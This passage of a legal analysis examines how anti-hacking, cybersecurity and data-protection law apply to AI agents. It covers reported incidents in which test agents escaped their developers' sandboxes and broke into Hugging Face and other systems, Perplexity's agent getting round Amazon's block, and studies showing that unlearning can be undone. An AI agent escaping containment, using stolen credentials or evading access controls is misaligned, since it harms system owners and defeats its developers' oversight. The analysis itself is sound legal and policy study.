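Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The claimant must show one of five kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Hugging Face's clean-up, for which it hired outside specialists, probably cost well over $5,000. Damage to ten or more computers can make a crime more serious, but it is not one of the five harms that allow a civil claim. If each of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package cost its owner a few hundred dollars to clean, the owners would need to combine their losses to reach $5,000.

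A civil claimant has to prove the same violation as a prosecutor, including intentional access. In Amazon's civil case against Perplexity over a shopping agent, Perplexity had deliberately sent the agent to Amazon's site, so intent was not at issue in the same way as when an agent breaks in without being told to.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability, but Section 1030(g) leaves little room for this. It requires a violation and bars any action for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. A victim who alleges that the developer built a bad sandbox would do better with an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

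State anti-hacking statutes may also apply. According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute and unfair competition law, and OpenAI is contesting the case. Most offences under the computer-access statute require that the defendant "knowingly" accessed a computer, and wilful blindness is easier to argue under that wording than under "intentionally". California also bars defendants in civil cases from escaping liability merely because an AI system acted autonomously, but that rule does not establish the knowledge these offences require.

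### The United Kingdom, Australia and the Budapest Convention

Other countries' offences have much the same gap. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the accused must intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so someone like Morris would be guilty, but a developer whose agent escaped probably would not be. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a potential gap, because negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of serious harm may not be an offence.

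Section 3 of the Act does make it an offence to recklessly impair the operation of a computer. The offence is similar to § 1030(a)(5)(B). Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the accused must know that what they did was unauthorised.

A person commits an offence under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code only if they cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause it and know that it is unauthorised. Conduct that substantially contributes to the access counts as causing it, so starting the test might well qualify.

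Australia also has an unusual rule that lets a court attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence. A prosecutor can prove authorisation or permission by showing a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. In a case like that of the agent that accessed the Medicare portal in June, a prosecutor could therefore look at how the developer had reacted to earlier escapes, without having to find one employee who wanted the break-in. This comes closer to reaching a careless developer than anything in the CFAA, but it is far from certain to work, because tolerating loose sandboxes is not obviously the same as tolerating hacking.

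All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, which requires its members to make access to a computer system "without right" a crime "when committed intentionally". Members must also hold companies liable when poor supervision by a senior person makes an offence possible. That rule does not fit the 2026 incidents, because the offence must be committed by a "natural person", meaning a human being. But the treaty sets only a minimum, so any member could also make it a crime to recklessly release a hacking agent.

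### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would create roughly this kind of liability in the United States. Hawley had previewed it in a newspaper article and at a Senate hearing the day before. He told the hearing that an AI agent is a product and that its makers should answer for the harm it causes if they make it recklessly.

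According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the bill would apply provisions of the CFAA to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. This would close the gap over access because, instead of proving that the company meant to enter the victim's computer, a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew it was running the agent, which is never in doubt in a test.

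The summary doesn't make clear whether the user or the agent has to be reckless. Read literally, it requires the agent to be reckless, which brings back the argument about whether software can have a state of mind. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley as saying that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". That version makes more sense, and it would create the recklessness offence that Cohen and colleagues try to find in the present statute.

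Under the bill, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. This would include companies that built an agent for someone else to run. "Reason to know" is close to negligence, a low standard for a crime. Hawley describes the bill as allowing charges against companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct, which is a stricter test. The difference matters less for a company like OpenAI, which routinely measures its models' hacking ability, than for a small firm that adapts someone else's model. Civil liability on this basis would also conflict with the CFAA's bar on suits over negligent software design, unless Congress changed that too.

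Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. In a test run without filters, the sandbox would have to be that safeguard. OpenAI had a sandbox but had seen agents escape before, and Anthropic had not checked every route out of its sandbox. A jury could find against either company, though on these facts Anthropic might find its conduct harder to defend.

The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general seek injunctions against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Under § 1030(g), only someone who has suffered damage or loss can seek an injunction, and a victim may not want to. Hugging Face, for example, has been friendly with OpenAI since the attack. State officials could act without the victim and without waiting for the Justice Department. They would still need an offence or an attempt, so they could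 not use this power to inspect a sandbox before a test begins.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the bill resembles making car manufacturers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison is fair when a criminal uses an agent for hacking, and a court would need to interpret "reasonable safeguards" sensibly in such cases. It doesn't fit the July attack, in which the agent left its developer's own test environment without a criminal directing it.

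RedState also objects that heavy liability would slow American developers in their competition with China, a worry that several Republican senators voiced at the hearing. The effect would depend on what courts required. If a company could satisfy the law by checking for open routes to the internet and reading its alerts, compliance would slow it only slightly. A vague standard backed by prison might make companies more timid. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies should face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly.

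Speakers at a congressional panel on 13 October also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). They noted that responsibility can be hard to assign when several parties have modified an openly published model. The operator clause addresses the concern about intent fairly well if it requires human recklessness. The developer clause addresses it less well, because someone could commit a crime under it by failing to realise what a model could do.

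The bill's prospects in this Congress are poor. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing closed without agreement on next steps and that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen if the bill passed. If it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

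## Does the law help keep AI agents out of other people's systems?

Anti-hacking law prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization", so whether it applies depends a good deal on how the owner has told outsiders to stay out. A password check does this clearly, but it is much less certain that a sentence in the terms of service is enough. Courts were arguing about the difference long before AI agents existed.

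### Gates, passwords and public pages

The leading case concerns Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. His login was valid, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the CFAA with exceeding his authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three. It described the test under the statute as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area of it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his corrupt reason for doing so made no difference. The Court feared that on the prosecutors' reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company rules would be a criminal.

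In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier, as the term suggests, or can also be a contract or policy.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the test to public web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ used automated software to collect LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and had tried to block the software. The court thought the CFAA probably did not apply, because a page open to everyone has no gate. LinkedIn eventually won under its user agreement, which the trial court found hiQ had broken. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

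A letter withdrawing permission has more legal effect when the pages are behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power had entered Facebook accounts with the account holders' permission. The same appeals court held that Power's further access was unauthorised once Facebook had written to withdraw its own permission, even if the users still consented.

This uncertainty would not help OpenAI much over the attack on Hugging Face, because access was plainly barred and the doubt is about intent.

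### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeal about an AI agent and the CFAA involved Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its optional Assistant can find and buy things on Amazon when the user asks. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next on the page.

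Amazon said it had warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024, according to *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026). Amazon put up a technical block in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Blocking was difficult because websites recognise a browser by its user-agent string, a short label sent with each request. Amazon sued in November 2025, and its complaint, as summarised by HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser used Google Chrome's label.

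On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after receiving a letter telling it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from those systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, while it considered the appeal.

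At the June hearing, the appeal judges wondered who was really entering Amazon's computers. One of them, Eric Tung, said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

On 4 August the panel unanimously lifted the injunction. Following *Van Buren*, it took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and then asked who had entered. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

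- Perplexity had not entered directly, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers.
- Perplexity had not entered by means of the Assistant either. The user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry.
- The Assistant could not be the intruder, because the CFAA concerns access by a person. In a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

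The judges also gave Perplexity the benefit of the doubt that a criminal statute allows a defendant, even though this was a civil case. They worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make users criminals for sending an agent to their own accounts. Amazon also had not shown that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. HaystackID notes that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company had claimed.

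So the court never had to decide whether Amazon's letters and blocks had made access to its systems unauthorized. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the decision depended on who had accessed those systems.

That distinction is thin, because Perplexity's servers chose the Assistant's moves in much the way they would have if the browser had been running in Perplexity's own data centre. Yet Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites, so a developer can improve its legal position by moving the browser off its own computers without changing what the agent does. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, comments that a provider may become the legally relevant actor if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

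Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the appeal and lost again on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to Constantin (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Evidence that Perplexity's machines did contact Amazon's would remove the main factual basis of the August ruling. On 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

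### Agents that act for nobody

A user with an Amazon account had told the Assistant to go shopping, so the court could treat that user as the one accessing Amazon's systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such user, because OpenAI itself was using them. The ruling might therefore even help a claimant prove that OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face's machines, though not that it intended to.

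The ruling also gives little guidance on permission. People can reasonably disagree about whether a customer may let an agent into their own account against the shop's wishes, but nobody could argue that an agent holding stolen passwords has permission. The panel confined its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it, left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and accepted that more autonomous designs could present different facts.

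In an awkward case between the two, a user asks an agent to find a cheap supplier, and the agent guesses a password and reads a stranger's price list. On the August reasoning, the user might be the one who accessed the stranger's computer, despite never having thought of breaking in. HaystackID cites the technology writer Mike Masnick's worry that toolmakers escape liability while their customers bear the risk. Here, quite possibly neither the toolmaker nor the user would have committed the offence, because neither intended the entry. The evidence would also be hard to collect, since the user's request may be on a laptop while the record of the agent's steps is on the provider's servers.

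### Terms of service, robots.txt and copyright law

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon acted on this on 20 September, when it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, with a popup saying that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". The popup cites a contract, but a technical block keeps Muse out. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

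A contract binds only those who have agreed to it. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California court held that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out, even though it had Facebook and Instagram accounts. An agent that escapes from a test and enters a system through a software flaw has never seen the terms, and its developer may have no contract with the victim. Terms of service therefore help Amazon against its own customers but are little help to the accounting firm whose server an agent entered by mistake.

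Robots.txt is weaker still. It is a text file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should leave alone. Nothing happens to a crawler that ignores it. The 2022 technical standard for these files states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Publishers have tried to give robots.txt legal force through section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this when its crawlers ignored the file. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Claims about barriers that actually stop software have fared better. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a California court found that a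 program for getting past the distorted-letter puzzles on a ticket site probably violated section 1201. Reddit and Google both brought cases in late 2025 over SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated software out of its search results. These cases test how the law treats measures that fall between a request and a complete barrier.

Section 1201 could matter for escaped agents because a victim who sues under it does not have to prove that the defendant intended to circumvent anything. A court may reduce the damages, even to nothing, for a defendant who had no reason to know it was breaking the law, which implies that such a defendant is still liable. The agents took private code from Hugging Face, and code is normally a copyrighted work. But a New York court held in 2004 that logging in with someone else's valid password is not circumvention, so a claim would be stronger if the agent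 had defeated the login check itself. The section also protects only copyrighted works, so it would not help a victim whose server an agent had merely crashed.

European rules give robots.txt somewhat more weight. AI companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models commit to following these files when they crawl the web. But the commitment covers crawlers that the developer already controls, and has little to do with an agent that has escaped its developer's control.

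### A bill that would make platforms admit agents

Amazon is trying to keep agents out, but Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would make large platforms let some of them in. The bill would give people the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, bank, book travel or manage social media accounts for them. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface that admits such agents on the same terms as the user, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office.

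Only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could use this right. They would have to act with reasonable care, follow the user's directions and keep real-time records of their actions. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered or had repeatedly engaged in fraudulent or malicious activity, or if the user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse for privacy or security reasons, but it would have to publish a report explaining why and give the provider time (14 days in the draft) to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could charge for excessive traffic, such as requests from an agent that checks one price thousands of times an hour.

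Warner's bill would reverse much of what Amazon has been trying to achieve with its Conditions of Use. Its effect on containment would be mixed. More agents would have a legal way into more accounts, and an agent that went wrong there would already be logged in. But a platform that knows which agents are registered can treat unidentified ones with more suspicion, and the records would show who had sent an agent and what it did. An agent that has escaped from a test will not register, so the owner of the system still has to keep it out. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, Warner's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

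### Laws that make targets harder to enter

Cybersecurity statutes approach the problem from the victim's end. They require organisations to secure their systems and manufacturers to sell safer products, and it makes no difference to these duties whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign government or a lost AI agent. (The same laws can also bind an AI company as the owner of a network. Duties to contain its models are a separate matter.)

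The European Union's two main laws of this kind are the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers organisations that provide important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers hardware and software products. In the UK, regulations from 2018 cover some of what NIS2 covers, and the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend those regulations.

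| Law | Whom it binds | Security duties | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing | Proportionate measures against security risks, including access controls, backups, incident handling and checks on suppliers | Early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |
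| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | From December 2027: no known exploitable flaws at sale, secure default settings, and security updates normally for at least five years | Since 11 September 2026: early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe incident affecting its security |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Adds data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical | Proportionate measures against security risks | Initial notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72 |

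NIS2 also makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing the security measures. An organisation in the directive's most important category can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties limit an agent only by leaving it fewer ways into a system and less to find there. That can help a lot. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July attack, whereas two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents had entered had noticed nothing. Victims, like developers, cannot report an incident they have not detected, so the requirement to have incident-handling systems probably matters more than the 24-hour deadline.

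Speed is another difficulty. The agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Even if a victim had discovered the intrusion immediately, a first warning sent just before the deadline would have come about half a day too late to prevent that. The warning could still protect the next target, especially if the agents were using a flaw in a product other organisations also run.

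The ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws does not cover unknown flaws, which a skilled intruder can find. In the ExploitGym experiments, GPT-5.5 often got in through flaws that the testers had not assigned. Secure default settings and narrow permissions help more, because they limit what an intruder can do after getting in through an unknown flaw.

The wording of the reporting duty is also a problem. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and a manufacturer could argue that an escaped test agent is not a malicious actor. A regulator should reject that reading, since the flaw is equally dangerous whoever found it, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it. A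 company under attack will seldom know within 24 hours what kind of intruder it has.

These laws leave out many possible victims. Accounting is not one of the NIS2 sectors, so the small accounting firm would have no duty under the directive to secure its server. It would mainly benefit indirectly, from software its suppliers had to make safer and cloud services that had to protect themselves, and only if it installed the updates.

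## Can data-protection law stop or undo an AI system?

The small accounting firm that falls outside NIS2 still has duties under the GDPR, because its client files contain personal data. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation in the European Union, whatever its size or sector. It also lets a regulator order a company to stop using people's data immediately. Italy has used that power against several chatbots, including ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

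### What the GDPR can reach

Personal data is any information about a person who is identified or could be. Processing is almost anything one can do with such information, including collecting, storing, reading and deleting it. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. (A cloud company that merely stores it on the controller's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties.)

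Under Article 58(2) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (GDPR.eu), a national data-protection authority can reprimand a controller or order it to bring its processing into line with the law by a deadline. Point (f) allows the authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It can also order the erasure of data. A company that ignores a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Italy it also risks criminal penalties, as the country's data-protection authority, the Garante (2023), reminded OpenAI in its first order on ChatGPT.

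Such an order can shut down a public chatbot, because the chatbot cannot serve users without processing their account details and messages. The order has much less effect on a model without users. For example, a developer under a ban could keep testing a hacking agent in its own laboratory, against dummy servers that hold only invented names.

Much of the harm an agent can do involves no personal data. It could crash the controls of a water pump, steal another developer's model weights, or fill a rented server with copies of itself. An intruder usually comes across some personal data, since usernames, email addresses and many server logs count, but a data-protection authority's powers then extend only to that data. The authority could order the developer to delete what the agent had copied, and the developer could obey without closing the route the agent used to get out.

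### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details might also have been visible. After press reports of the fault, the Garante opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president issued an emergency order without waiting for the full board to meet.

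In *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, Liguori and Foco (2023) list four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, which breached the GDPR's principle of accuracy. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13. The fault that started the investigation was not among the grounds.

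The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, and set two further tasks with later deadlines. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

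OpenAI listed its changes in a letter of that date, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises:

- It published a privacy policy covering the training of its models and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages.
- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its erasure, and let users opt out of having their chats used for training.
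- It named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training, which means that a company weighs its own interests against people's rights and does not have to ask their consent.
- It asked new users for their date of birth and turned away those under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

None of this required OpenAI to change the model. One condition came close, requiring that people be able to have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, and offered an email address and the same form.

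The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. That is fair, and few other legal measures have taken an AI service offline so quickly. But OpenAI blocked the service itself, wanted its Italian users back, and could easily meet the conditions.

### The fine and the Irish office

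The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the March 2023 breach, training without an identified legal basis, giving inadequate privacy information and having no age checks. It also punished OpenAI for arranging a newspaper interview and advertisements, as part of an information campaign required by the April 2023 order, without first agreeing the content with the authority.

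OpenAI did not have to pay the fine while challenging it, but had to provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority on processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision.

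The Garante had sent the continuing breaches to Ireland and kept those that had ended. The dispute was partly about the word "mainly" in a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The opinion said that the problem of a company moving or opening its main office mid-case arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

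Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take it up. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the company opened its Irish office, because Ireland's power comes from that office. If so, a company could launch a product unlawfully, open an office when a fine looks likely, and leave no authority able to act. The court followed the EDPB's opinion fairly closely but did not explain how Ireland's power would extend back to 2022. Until the Irish authority or a higher court addresses this, there appears to be a gap in enforcement.

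Emergency bans are legally safer, because the court acknowledged that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any affected authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. These measures can last up to three months, three times as long as the ChatGPT ban lasted.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they used personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority banned them from processing the data of people in Italy.

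The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejects the companies' argument because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. DeepSeek plainly did, since people in Italy could use it. The Garante found that the companies had not answered its main questions, had published an incomplete privacy policy only in English, stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and had no representative in the EU. It called the ban "definitive", although the investigation was still open.

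The ban blocked very little. The companies had already removed the app from Apple's and Google's stores. On the day of the order, the Garante found that the website still worked and that existing users could log in. New registrations were limited, which DeepSeek blamed on a cyberattack. The ban was addressed to the two companies and did not require internet providers to block the site. It also did not affect people who ran the model on their own machines, since they send DeepSeek no data. The model and code were freely available, as the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen points out.

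Italians with an account could still open DeepSeek in a browser when the order was issued, so the Cross-Border Data Forum's description of it as effectively excluded from the Italian market seems too strong. OpenAI had obeyed by blocking access from all of Italy, but DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a search engine that matches a face against them. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. Several European authorities found that it was unlawfully processing their residents' biometric data, and ordered it to stop and to delete the data.

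| Country | Date | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied |
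| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

The EU fines come to about €96 million, and Clearview has paid none of it as far as anyone has reported. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview called the decision unenforceable, and the authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Clearview has no assets or customers in Europe, so it has little to lose there.

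The British case was about whether the GDPR applied to Clearview. The regulation, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring by its customers. But those customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal concluded that the activities of foreign governments fell outside the regulation. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that a private company is not exempt because it sells to a foreign state, and sent the case back for the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's other objections. The regulator had won on jurisdiction, but more than three years after imposing the fine it had still not collected any money.

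### Why deleting a record does not remove it from a model

Authorities have had more success when they intervened before training. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta began the training almost a year later, with better notices, easier ways to object, and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites both cases as evidence that authorities can achieve a good deal without a fine.

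After training, the difficulty of removing a person's data is technical. During training, a program shows the model a small batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No single weight stores a particular person's record. A sentence about her may have changed billions of weights, and later sentences changed the same ones. Deleting her record from the dataset keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the existing weights.

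The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This may take an afternoon for a small model, but for a frontier model it can take months and cost many millions, which is far out of proportion to one person's request. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. But large language models owe much of their ability to learning from all the data together.

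Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the finished model. One method reverses the training step to make the model less likely to predict the unwanted text, while further training on other text preserves its general ability. The model may then stop producing the unwanted text, but experiments published in 2025 suggest that it often retains the information.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) by quantising models after unlearning. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely to save memory, and people who run models do it routinely. Before quantisation, models treated with methods designed to preserve their general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantisation to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. This is probably because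 unlearning had moved the weights only slightly, and rounding put many of them back where they had been. Che and colleagues (2025) found that as few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods.

A more promising approach is to train a fresh or partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate one that has been through unlearning. The copy learns the model's behaviour without the traces of unlearned material left in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues reported that this resisted attempts to recover that material about as well as full retraining did, with 60 to 80% of the computing. This is an advance, but it still takes far too much computing to repeat for every erasure request.

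These experiments mostly dealt with large bodies of text or whole fields of knowledge. A person who appears once on an obscure web page may have left nothing extractable in the model. But an authority that checks for erasure only by prompting the model cannot tell whether the information is gone or just doesn't appear in the answers. It would need access to the weights, and staff who know how to extract information from them.

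### The EDPB on unlawfully trained models

The dispute with Meta led the Irish authority to ask the EDPB for general guidance. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB decided that whether a model itself contains personal data depends on the model. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that people's data could be extracted from it or come out in response to ordinary questions. The developer must be able to document this.

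If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, using it may be unlawful too. When the same company trains and uses the model, the EDPB leaves this to a case-by-case assessment. Another company that adopts the model should first check appropriately how the developer trained it. If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, provided the use involves no other personal data. The unlawful training can still lead to a fine, but it does not make later use of the model unlawful.

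The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thinks that European law already lets an authority order the erasure of the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that is not possible, the authority may order a developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The EDPB's opinion is only guidance, though, and no court has tested the power to erase a model on a large general-purpose one.

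The anonymity test is an odd way to contain AI because it depends on what a model reveals about people, not on what else it can do. The GDPR would cover a weak chatbot that recites people's home addresses, but not the weights of a model that is expert at breaking into computers and reveals nothing about anyone.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models. It relies mainly on its power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices and on a statute protecting children's privacy online.

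Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it misled users about when the app applied face recognition to their pictures, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement, announced in January 2021, required it to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with users' data. In March 2022 WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about an app that collected the data of children under 13 without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms they had derived from the children's data.

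The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system flagged innocent customers. A December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

These orders apply to the model itself, which avoids the difficulty of unlearning. No one had to show that the weights contained or could reveal personal data, because it was enough that the company had built the model with data it should not have used. But the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose them on an unwilling defendant. All three cases concerned specialised systems that were fairly cheap to replace. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had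 already built a newer face-recognition model without its users' photos. Deleting a general-purpose model over a small part of its training data would be a far harsher penalty, and a developer would probably fight it.

### When an agent takes personal data

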